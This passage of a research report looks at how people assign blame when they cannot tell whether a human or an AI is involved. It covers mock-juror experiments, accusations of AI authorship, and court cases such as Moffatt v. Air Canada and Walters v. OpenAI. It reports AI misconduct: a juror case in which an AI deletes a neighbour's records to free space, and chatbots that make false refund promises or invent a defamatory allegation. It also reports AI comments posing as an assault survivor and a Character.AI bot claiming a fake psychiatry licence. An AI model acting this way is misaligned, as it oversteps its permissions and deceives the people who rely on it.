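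In the first experiment, with about 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. In both cases, the misconduct led people to expect more wrongdoing from assistants of the same kind in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, these expectations rose from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbots and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human assistants. The two increases did not differ significantly.

The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. Ezal's misconduct still made people think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but did not make them think worse of humans in general when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. Part of the reason may be that people know many humans, so one more bad example barely changes their view of humans in general. Most people have met far fewer AIs, and some of their suspicion of other AIs could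 be reasonable, because many support bots may run on the same model and share its faults.

The same experiments hint at what happens when people are wrong about who misbehaved. Guests who take Maya for an employee should think worse of the hotel's other staff after her false promise, and guests who take a careless employee for a bot should think worse of bots. This is an inference, because every participant knew whether the assistant was a human or an AI.

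### When the AI cannot bear the blame

Joo's participants could assign part of the responsibility to the AI, but a court cannot hold an AI liable because it is not a legal person, as a human or a company is. Nguyen and colleagues tested what mock jurors do with the AI's share of responsibility once they learn that it cannot be liable.

The 199 participants were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. They first learned a simplified version of legal fault, in which an action counts as fault only if it lacked reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. Each then judged two of four invented cases that involved a $100,000 loss. They divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that developed and deployed it, and the AI itself.

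Of the 190 people who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Blaming the AI was much more common where it had clearly contributed. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an AI to speed up a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records to make space. One juror put 65% of the fault on the AI and none on its maker, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved in the deletion. Another also blamed the AI, but pointed out that it could delete only what its maker allowed. The two jurors disagreed about the AI's independence, the factor that also changed how people assigned blame in Carro and Lagnado's experiments.

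Mock jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used themselves were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case. This seems to conflict with Joo's results, but Joo changed how people saw the particular AI that had done wrong.

Next, the researchers told participants that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. Three jurors who had given identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript responded differently to this change.

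| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B increased the other shares in proportion, so the victim's 10% became 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 12%. Juror C moved the AI's share, and some of the company's, to the victim and the user. If the victim's own fault reduces the compensation by the same percentage, the victim can recover at most $90,000 with juror A, $88,000 with juror B and $75,000 with juror C.

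Nguyen and colleagues call blame that moves from the AI to the victim or the user "blame leakage", and measure it in two ways. The absolute measure counts any part of the AI's share that the company does not take over, so both B and C leaked blame. By this measure, 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI showed leakage (73%). The proportional measure counts only the blame the victim or the user gains beyond what they would if everyone's share grew in proportion, so only C leaked blame. By this measure, 26 of 95 judgements showed leakage (27%).

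The higher figure is based on the assumption that a company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer usually answers for an employee. That is reasonable for a hotel whose bot speaks for it, but less so for the experiment. About a quarter of the judgements that blamed the AI came from two cases in which the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so jurors who refused to blame the company in those cases were right on the facts.

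The lower figure is safer, but it may still include jurors who just changed their minds. Every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so no comparison group judged the case a second time without being told this. Both percentages also leave out the three-quarters of judgements that never blamed the AI. Leakage occurred in 18% of all judgements by the higher estimate and 7% by the lower.

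### The husband who did not call back

One of the four cases is about a person who mistakes an AI-made voice for a human one. A fan of a TikTok influencer makes fake recordings of her crying that she has been kidnapped, and posts them on a fan forum. The fan makes some with ordinary voice-cloning software and one with a generative AI tool. A scammer plays one of the recordings to the influencer's husband over the phone. He panics and sends $100,000 without calling his wife, even though her phone is on all day. The police find neither the scammer nor the money and cannot tell which recording the scammer used. The couple sue the fan and the company that made the AI tool.

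Under the Path Model, the husband helped cause the loss and could have prevented it, but had no special obligation to be more careful than anyone else. The fan could also have prevented it, and was obliged to because the forum's rules banned fake recordings of real people. The researchers wrote the case so that the couple would bear about 20% of the fault and the fan 80%, and the jurors' average came close to this once the AI was excluded. A 20% share would reduce the couple's compensation by $20,000 because the husband failed to verify the call.

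Jurors disagreed widely, which the average doesn't show. In one part of the experiment, only seven of 44 jurors gave the couple between 1% and 20% of the fault. The rest gave them either none or more than 20%.

Several features of the case probably raised the couple's share. Jurors knew from the start that the voice was fake, while the husband heard what sounded like his wife crying. The materials stated that his failure to verify had made the scam succeed. Jurors also could not assign any fault to the scammer, so they had to divide all of it among people who had not meant to steal the money. The result is therefore poor evidence of how much people would blame such a victim unprompted, but it does show that many jurors will blame someone deceived by an imitation for failing to check.

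Jurors gave the AI a share of the blame in only 16% of the judgements on this case. Even when a fake voice is essential to a fraud, people may rarely blame the software, at least when a human made the recording and nobody knows whether the AI produced the one that caused the harm.

### Showing jurors what the percentages cost

Small changes in fault can have large effects on compensation. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so the couple in the voice-cloning case would receive no compensation if they were even 1% at fault. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. If the couple had 19% of the fault, the company 1% and the fan 80%, the couple could collect $81,000 from the company alone, which would matter a great deal if the fan had no money.

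In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained either one such rule or a rule without a sudden jump, and an on-screen calculator showed what each division of fault would be worth. They expected some jurors to adjust their findings to help the victim, but few did. Jurors crossed a critical threshold in 10 of 258 judgements with such a rule and 3 of 131 without one. None of the four rules had a significant effect on its own, and together they raised the share of outcomes that favoured the victim by about four percentage points.

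The jurors whose changes crossed a legal threshold did not mention money. One lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and called it a small adjustment. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold for making it pay everyone's share. This juror assumed the company had promised to keep users' data safe, but the case description included no such promise.

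Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. Victims could then still collect damages if jurors had shifted the AI's blame to a user who could not pay. The proposal would not help where jurors shifted that blame to the victim, and the evidence that jurors would not invent fault is weak. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the judgements started close enough to the threshold for a small change to matter, and real jurors discuss a case together instead of filling in a form alone.

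### Blame when the counterpart's identity is unclear

None of these experiments measured blame while participants were unsure whether the wrongdoer was a human or an AI, or told them which it was only after the harm. A limited search of the literature found no other experiments that did either. Researchers usually try to remove this uncertainty. Manoli and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension check that included whether the assistant was human or AI. Petersen and Almor excluded participants who badly misremembered the story, including one who wrote that an online doctor had handed out medicine. Such exclusions are sensible in a study of known AI, but they leave unknown how people who confuse humans and AI would react.

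The closest experiment studied messages that an AI may have helped to write. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had students exchange messages by phone with a partner to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner worked for the researchers and either went along with the student or blocked any agreement. Half the students used WhatsApp. The other half used Google Allo, an app with smart replies, and could not see whether their partner was sending any. The partner sent none. The analysis covers 98 conversations.

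When the conversation failed, students on WhatsApp assigned 84% of the responsibility to their partner, while students on Allo assigned 64% to their partner and 16% to the AI. Both groups assigned about the same share to themselves. A few students blamed the AI heavily, and without the extreme answers its average share was about 8%. When the conversation succeeded, students gave the AI almost no credit. Hohenstein and Jung describe the AI as a moral crumple zone that takes blame for the partner, the reverse of the usual case in which a human takes the blame for a machine.

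The comparison has a flaw, because only the students on Allo could assign responsibility to an AI. The shares had to total 100%, so adding a third option tends to reduce the other two. The trust ratings did not have this problem, and they were also higher for partners on Allo (3.0, compared with 1.9 on WhatsApp, after failed conversations). But the two groups used different apps, and the students on Allo could send AI suggestions themselves, so the AI may have influenced their own side of the argument.

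The later study of smart replies, by Hohenstein and other colleagues, seems to contradict this, since people thought less of partners they suspected of using the AI's suggestions. Both results could be true, because an AI in the conversation gives people another reason for a partner's stubbornness, while a partner who seems to have let the AI write for them looks lazy or cold. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

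Any further conclusions about unclear identity are inferences. In the money games and the email experiments, people treated an unknown counterpart much like a human unless something made them think of AI. If they do the same when something goes wrong, they will blame an undisclosed bot as much as they would a human. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, a human who chose to do wrong got 94 points of blame, and an AI that did so got 74. A guest who thought Maya was equally likely to be either, and averaged the two, would assign 84. These numbers come from a story about a bank robbery and would not carry over to a hotel refund, but the direction might, in which case the guest would be angrier at Maya than at a known bot. If blaming one party reduces blame on another, as Meier and colleagues found, the guest might also blame the hotel less.

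When mock jurors who had blamed an AI learned that it could not bear fault, most did not shift its whole share of the blame to the company, and some shifted part of it to the victim. A guest who discovers that Maya never existed might likewise accept some of the blame for not having noticed. The guest might instead shift all of it to the hotel and add more for the deception.

An experiment could test this directly by showing every participant the same chat with the same false promise. Researchers would tell some participants beforehand that Maya is a bot, tell others only after the refund fails to arrive, and tell the rest nothing. Participants would then rate how much Maya, the hotel and they themselves were to blame, using a separate scale for each so that blaming one more wouldn't require blaming another less. Researchers would have to ask last what participants had believed Maya to be,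 because asking earlier could make them suspicious.

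## Surveys and records from everyday use: calls, marketplaces, forums and companion apps

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but people outside the laboratory are often unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, and some leave records of it. They accuse strangers of being bots, complain about books they think a machine wrote, and upload odd phone calls. Such records can show that something happens and how it unfolds, but seldom what caused it, because nobody randomly assigned people to meet a human or an AI.

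They are even weaker evidence of how often something happens. Customers who never notice a bot don't complain about it, so the most successful deceptions are the least likely to be recorded. People who feel wronged, on the other hand, post a great deal. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counted 108 Reddit posts about students falsely accused of cheating with AI, and 33 about students who had cheated with AI and got caught. Guilty students have less reason to post, and some who claim to be innocent may be lying, so these counts don't show that three in four accusations are false.

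### Live chats and phone calls

In a study by Tom Kelleher and colleagues, 172 people used live chats from companies such as Amazon, Best Buy and Express, then said whether they had talked to a human or a machine. The University of Florida's *Are you talking to a chatbot?* (2021) reports that 63 of them (37%) could not tell. According to the UF College of Journalism and Communications' *AI Communication and Technology*, some of the 63 took a bot for a human and others took a human for a bot, but neither account gives separate figures. Guessing would have produced about 86 wrong answers, so participants did somewhat better than chance.

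The study predates ChatGPT, and today's bots would probably fool more people. The human agents may have caused some of the errors, since Kelleher notes that an agent can be so scripted that customers feel they are talking to a machine.

A second study by the same team, with 375 people according to the Institute for Public Relations, found that people who found an agent more humanlike also trusted the company more. They apparently took a humanlike chat as a sign that the company had invested in its relationship with them. The finding is a correlation, and a chat that quickly solves a problem might seem more human and more trustworthy.

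Jonas Ivarsson and Oskar Lindwall of the University of Gothenburg examined how suspicion arises during a call. They analysed recorded conversations turn by turn, including one in which a bot phones a human, one in which one human phones another, and several in which humans phone a bot.

The first call comes from Google's 2018 demonstration of Duplex, a service that phones small businesses to make bookings. An employee at a hair salon books an appointment for the caller and gives no sign of finding anything strange, even when the caller says a casual "mhm". When Google played the recording to an audience of software developers, who knew that the caller was a bot, they burst out laughing at the "mhm".

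In the second call, a journalist's demonstration of the same service, a human caller books a table at a restaurant. People who watched the video online listed supposed signs that the caller was a bot, such as a pause of a second and a half at the start and how abruptly the caller came to the point. One viewer joked that this was just a human speaking to a human, and another replied that the joker had been fooled by a very good voice. Technology journalists later discovered that Google was using people to make some of the calls, partly to collect examples for training the system. Meta used the same arrangement eight years later in its test of the Muse agent.

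The viewers had good reason to expect a bot, because Google had announced the service as AI. But they were wrong to treat the pause as further evidence, since human callers pause too. Ivarsson and Lindwall argue that people who listen for a bot will tend to find signs of one whoever is speaking.

The third set of calls involves Lenny, a collection of recordings of an elderly man's voice that wastes the time of unwanted callers. After a greeting, the program waits for a second and a half of silence before playing the next recording. Lenny first says he can barely hear, then agrees in two recordings, and then twelve others repeat in a loop. The University of Gothenburg's *The influence of AI on trust in human interaction* describes a would-be scammer who listens patiently to Lenny's confused stories, although other callers were ordinary salespeople. Merve Sahin and colleagues had earlier analysed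 200 of the calls, which lasted ten minutes on average. Only 5% of callers said they had realised they were talking to a machine, though others may have realised it and hung up without saying so.

The Lenny program understood nothing, so the callers had to make sense of its replies. They took "yes" as an answer to whatever they had just asked. When Lenny told the same story twice, some concluded that he was senile. One caller asked whether Lenny was a robot, and then stayed on the line for more than 20 minutes to test it.

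Lenny shows how little a machine needs to do to pass as human when nobody suspects it. But these callers were trying to sell something or scam someone, so they had a reason to tolerate nonsense. A customer with a locked account would probably lose patience sooner.

Ivarsson and Lindwall recommend that bots always identify themselves, and suggest that their voices could sound synthetic. These measures would have let the salon employee know that the caller was an AI, but would not have helped viewers of the restaurant call, who already believed that its caller was an AI because Google had presented the service that way.

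### Readers who accuse books

Book reviews record suspicions of AI authorship that no researcher prompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. An LLM scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted scores of five or more out of ten as accusations.

| Category | Critical reviews | Flagged as accusations | Share |
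|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| All | 863 | 38 | 4.4% |

Both self-help reviews were flagged because of scoring errors. One was from 2018 and speculated about a human ghostwriter. Dibia reports suspicion in all eight categories, but without these two reviews it appears in only seven. All 13 accusations against books on generative AI concern the same three titles.

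Dibia took the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and deliberately included many with one star. The 4.4% therefore describes the criticism shoppers are most likely to see, not the share of readers who suspect AI.

Only seven of the 36 genuine accusations were based on signs of how the book was made. Four of these were based on visible traces of AI, such as strange pictures in a colouring book, and three on the author not seeming to exist. Most of the others were based on the writing style, shallow content or poor writing, and seven came with no evidence. At least two accusations were false, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Nobody knows how many of the others were correct.

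Several reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas people who often use LLMs, in a study that Dibia cites, took flawless grammar as a sign of AI and small mistakes as a sign of a human. An author could therefore be suspected of using AI because of either good or bad grammar.

The subject of a book seems to affect how readers explain its faults. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about gardening, history or self-help. Reading about AI may make people more likely to think of it as an explanation. Books about AI may also be more likely to contain AI-written text, in which case the extra suspicion would be justified. Reviewers were more suspicious of self-published books than of those from established publishers, which fits the second explanation, but Dibia's data cannot separate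 the two.

An accusation is more credible when several reviewers make it independently and point to something specific. Eight books received at least two accusations, but reviewers cited evidence of how the book was made for only four of them. For example, one reviewer of a gardening guide wrote that its author did not exist and that it contained photographs of the wrong plants. Such photographs could harm a reader who trusted the guide, whether a human or an AI chose them, but if the author did not exist, the reader would have one fewer person to complain to.

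These accusations had no visible effect on sales rank. The accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, and the others 7.0. The most accused book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, although nine of its 18 most helpful critical reviews said AI had written it. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so the sample would miss any book that accusations had kept off the lists.

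### "Bot" as an insult

On social media, people who call someone a bot may not mean it literally. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected 22 million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They trained a language model to find the accusations and counted more than nine million.

Accusations made up an average of 17% of these replies each year before 2017 and 46% from 2017 on. The meaning of "bot" also changed. In the early years, people used it much like "software" and "script", and accused accounts that kept posting the same greeting or sent customers standard replies. From 2017, the words used most like "bot" included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations were about politics. In a sample of exchanges between Americans, accusations usually crossed political lines, most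 often with people on the left accusing people on the right.

Assenmacher and colleagues also used Botometer, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, to check 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused of being bots. More scored as probably human than as probably automated. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have slightly higher bot scores (a correlation of 0.23), but afterwards the relationship almost disappeared (0.08). Botometer makes mistakes too, so these scores cannot show how many accusations were false, but they do show that having many accusers is poor evidence that an account is a bot.

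Many people who called someone a bot were probably expressing contempt rather than a belief that they were dealing with a machine. The insult still affects the discussion, because people feel no need to answer a bot's argument. It is also hard for the accused to refute. In some exchanges, two people each insisted that the other was the bot.

Some accounts really are run by AI, which makes the insult more plausible. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) looked for machine-written text in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. By its conservative estimate, such text was rare overall but reached 9% in some communities in some months. Even at 9%, most accusations would be wrong if people judged posts as accurately as listeners judged voices in the speech study. A few users often posted much of the machine-written text, and its share has probably risen since then.

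Users of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated videos, have come to suspect one another of being bots, as well as doubting the videos. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes one user who found it suspicious that everyone replied in the same way and another who joked, "First day being a bot, how did I do?"

### What an accused person can do

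A call-centre worker mistaken for a bot has to prove that a human is speaking now. She can cough or giggle, as Jessica Lindsey does at Concentrix, but software can play a recorded cough. She might do better to offer a reference number and a manager's name, which would give the caller someone to hold accountable even though it would not prove she is human.

Writers and artists have a harder task because they must show that they did not use AI in the past. Some Chinese artists try to show this by drawing in front of an audience. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people for *But Can You Draw It Live?*, all of whom had taken part in an AI *duidu*, a bet over whether an artist used AI. The interviewees belonged to an online community in which people commission anime-style pictures, often of characters they invented.

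The accuser challenges the artist in public. If the artist accepts, they agree on the terms and choose an intermediary, who holds any money they stake, typically two or three times the price of the picture. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, to the accuser's specification. Community members compare the skill and method they saw with the disputed picture. They then vote on whether the artist used AI for it, and the loser pays or apologises.

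The participants described 20 outcomes, some of which may refer to the same bet. Accusers won ten bets, accused artists won none, eight were cancelled and two were still in progress. This could mean that accusers choose their targets well, or that the vote favours them. But Shen and colleagues interviewed far more accusers and intermediaries than accused artists, so artists who cleared their names may be missing from the sample. One of the three accused artists they interviewed reported cyberbullying to the police after her bet was cancelled.

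As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the test has a basic weakness. It shows whether an artist can draw in a certain way, not whether they used AI for the disputed picture. An honest artist may also draw badly while hundreds of suspicious people watch. A recording of the artist making the original picture would be better evidence, but the artist will have one only if they thought to make it before anyone complained.

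Collins (2026), in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, analysed more than 4,000 posts and comments about AI in a Reddit forum for professors, who discussed replacing take-home essays with in-class work and oral exams. Like the live drawing, an oral exam tests the person instead of the finished work. It is fairer than a public bet because every student takes it and nobody has to be accused first.

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, had no such test. She told NPR, in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), that a possible client said several AI detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw assured the client that she had written it herself but did not press the matter. The client paid for the sample and hired someone else. McGraw blames the detectors, while the client says the decision was based on experience and fit. Because the client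 could rely on the detectors' results without calling McGraw a liar, nobody had to answer for the accusation.

McGraw has since changed how she writes. She avoids dashes and certain phrases, and sometimes leaves out a comma so that the text looks more human. This may help with some detectors, but it is not a reliable way to convince people that a human wrote the text. The persona prompts in the Turing tests also told models to write carelessly, and some of the Amazon reviewers took careless writing as a sign of AI.

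Detectors can help an editor sort submissions, but a writer cannot question them. NPR describes a test of four detectors on 160 academic papers, in which the best one, Pangram, detected AI in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text. That figure shows how often Pangram missed AI text, not how often it wrongly flagged human text, which was McGraw's problem. In late 2022, another detector labeled a passage from science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written, with 98.7% confidence. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that many detectors measure how predictable a text is to an LLM, and that published books can seem predictable because the LLM learned from them.

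False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, a 2019 model, flagged posts from autism forums as AI-generated more often than other Reddit posts. The researchers assumed that the forum posts were by autistic people, and newer detectors may behave differently. Still, someone whose natural style resembles the writing a detector flags would have to write unnaturally to avoid suspicion.

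Submissions to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* doubled between 2021 and February 2023 as large numbers of AI-written stories arrived, and its editor, Neil Clarke, had to stop accepting new submissions for a time. He thinks an editor who suspects AI should reject the story without accusing the writer. This protects reputations, but a wrongly suspected writer will never learn why the story was rejected and cannot correct the editor's mistake.

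### Four months of undisclosed AI on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change the posters' minds. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them. They posted more than 1,700 comments in total, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

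404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Members had no way to know these people did not exist. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers notified them, as a planned step in the study.

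Afterwards, the blame fell on the researchers. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" and announced legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study, but the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

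Members were deceived into believing that the writer was human and that the experiences described were real. Readers can judge many policy arguments without knowing who wrote them, but when an argument begins with the writer's own assault, how much weight it deserves depends on whether the assault happened. An AI label would have revealed that the story was invented, because software cannot have been assaulted. But a human researcher who made up the same story would have misled members just as badly on the point that mattered most to them.

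This case also differs from that of the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, who knew that software had attacked him but not who ran it. Reddit members did not know about the software, but everyone knew whom to hold accountable once the researchers came forward. Someone running a propaganda campaign would not come forward, and could probably have continued for much longer, since the moderators of this closely managed forum apparently learned of the software only when the researchers told them.

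### When everyone says the host is responsible

In the holiday rental case described earlier, where software answered a guest's request for a French toast recipe, every company involved put the responsibility on the host. Jacobs reports in *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI* that Airbnb lets some hosts connect approved software to answer messages when they are unavailable, but expects them to remain reachable and their messages to be accurate. Airbnb suspended the hosts for reasons it said were unrelated to the AI, so the incident does not show that the company enforces those expectations.

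Another guest on Reddit described a booking confirmation in which the host disclosed using AI to communicate and reserved the right to correct anything the AI said. The guest asked which messages came from the AI, and eventually cancelled. The guest had good reason to be uneasy, because if a host can take back whatever the AI promises, a guest cannot rely on any message without knowing who wrote it. One cancellation doesn't show how guests in general would react.

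The notice was truthful, but like the general warning in the Michigan email experiment, it cast doubt on every message. A host could avoid much of that doubt by marking each AI message or by agreeing to stand by them all.

### What people think they can detect, and what they want to know

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), a study of websites where people share knowledge, combined a survey with interviews. Most survey respondents felt able to tell AI-generated content from human writing, but the people interviewed often struggled to do so. The contrast suggests that some respondents may have been overconfident, but the survey measured only their confidence and did not test their accuracy.

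Sora's users often could not tell AI videos from real footage, but they worried more about other people, predicting that older people and "Facebook moms" would be fooled. Some asked why the videos carried no visible mark. People who think only others need labels may support labelling but pay little attention to the labels they see.

What people want to know seems to depend on what they think they are getting. Collins distinguishes whether something is authentic from whether anyone has been deceived. A listener who discovers that a favourite band on Spotify is software may feel cheated, but hardly anyone minds if AI composed 20 seconds of music to introduce a podcast. The Chinese art buyers paid for a person's time and care, so undisclosed AI deprived them of part of what they bought, even if the picture was good. Many also worried that an artist might feed their character designs into an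 AI without permission, which a label on the finished picture would not reveal.

Kelleher makes a similar distinction about customer service. For an insurance quote, he would almost rather type his details into an app than make small talk, but if his house flooded he would want a real person. Sympathy is probably only part of the reason. A customer whose house has flooded may also need someone with the authority to make an exception, and a humanlike voice doesn't show that the speaker has it.

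People become attached to therapy apps they know to be software, just as they do to companion apps. Woebot, a mental health chatbot, reminds users that it is not human. In an observational study of 36,000 users, people still reported feeling that it cared about them, and one said it "felt like a real person".

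## Court rulings and disclosure laws: who is liable, and whether disclosure changes it

Suppose Maya, the hotel support chat, is a bot, and this time the guest cancels because of the promised $150 refund, which the hotel then refuses to pay. Whether the chat window disclosed that Maya was an AI can matter in different ways if the dispute reaches a regulator or a court.

Where the law requires disclosure, a regulator can punish a company that omits it, even if Maya's promise was true and the guest got the money. A fine normally goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate a guest who is still waiting for $150.

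A notice can also serve as a warning. People who claim compensation for a false statement usually have to show that they reasonably relied on it. If the chat window said "Maya is an AI and can make mistakes, so please check our refund rules", the hotel can argue that the guest should have checked. That argument depends mainly on the warning about mistakes rather than the disclosure that Maya is an AI.

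Or the notice may not affect the refund, because the hotel is responsible for whatever its support chat promises. A court that takes this view treats Maya like a clerk or a page on the hotel's website.

The guest must also have acted on the promise. If the guest cancelled before Maya made it, the promise caused no loss, and a claim based on reliance would fail whatever the notice said.

### Air Canada's chatbot

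A Canadian small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), involved similar facts. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline offers lower fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

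Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could apply later. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied within a week. Over the following months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

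Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline never explained its position, and the well-known argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself is Rivers's interpretation of it.

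Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading.
3. It made the statement carelessly.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer lost something as a result.

The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since the airline gave no reason why customers should trust another page more than the chatbot or check one part of its website against another. It made no difference whether the false information came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

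Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the lower fare. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.

Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and the reasoning does not depend on whether Moffatt believed otherwise. The same reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a bot that passes as a clerk, because a customer has even less reason to doubt a clerk.

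Still, small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms it did not submit, and gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. An airline that submitted its contract and showed that the chat included a clear warning might do better.

### ChatGPT's warnings

Warnings helped the defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. As Tedone (2026) recounts in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the court rejected the claim without a trial.

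The court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, as law professor Eric Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had conceded he suffered no actual damages.

Warnings mattered to the first two grounds. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and he had seen repeated disclaimers. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. On fault, the court counted OpenAI's warnings and its work to reduce errors as evidence that the company had taken care.

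Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The court disagreed because that would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher would have done and how OpenAI fell short, but he offered neither. A hotel guest might have such evidence, for instance that the hotel skipped a cheap monthly check that would have caught many false promises.

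The Georgia and Canadian rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Moffatt believed the chatbot and spent money because of it, whereas Riehl did not believe ChatGPT and Walters lost nothing. Air Canada's bot was also describing the airline's own rules, which customers can expect an airline to know, while ChatGPT was summarising somebody else's lawsuit.

In the Georgia case, the warnings Riehl received counted against Walters, the person who sued, because defamation depends on how readers understand a statement. Walters could do nothing about those warnings. This result seems fair when the only reader recognizes the falsehood, but it would be harder to defend if a less careful reader had believed the accusation and spread it.

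Eric Goldman thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about when developers are liable, but notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, such lawsuits have no future. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will keep carrying so much weight in court as AI becomes more accurate and people rely on it more. An English court might also have rejected the claim with little attention to warnings, because English law requires serious harm to reputation, which would be hard to show when one reader saw the accusation and did not believe it.

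In both cases, the user knew the counterpart was a chatbot. A company that hides its bot may sell more, but it is in a weaker position than OpenAI because it can't argue that customers ignored a warning it never gave them.

### Chatbots that claim medical licences

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", a character presented as a doctor of psychiatry. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

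When asked about a licence, Emilie claimed to have one in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid number. Users had interacted with this character about 45,500 times by mid-April. These are the state's allegations, not court findings.

Pennsylvania relies on a law against practising medicine without a licence, which does not require the state to show that anyone suffered harm. The state wants a court order to stop the conduct, not compensation for users.

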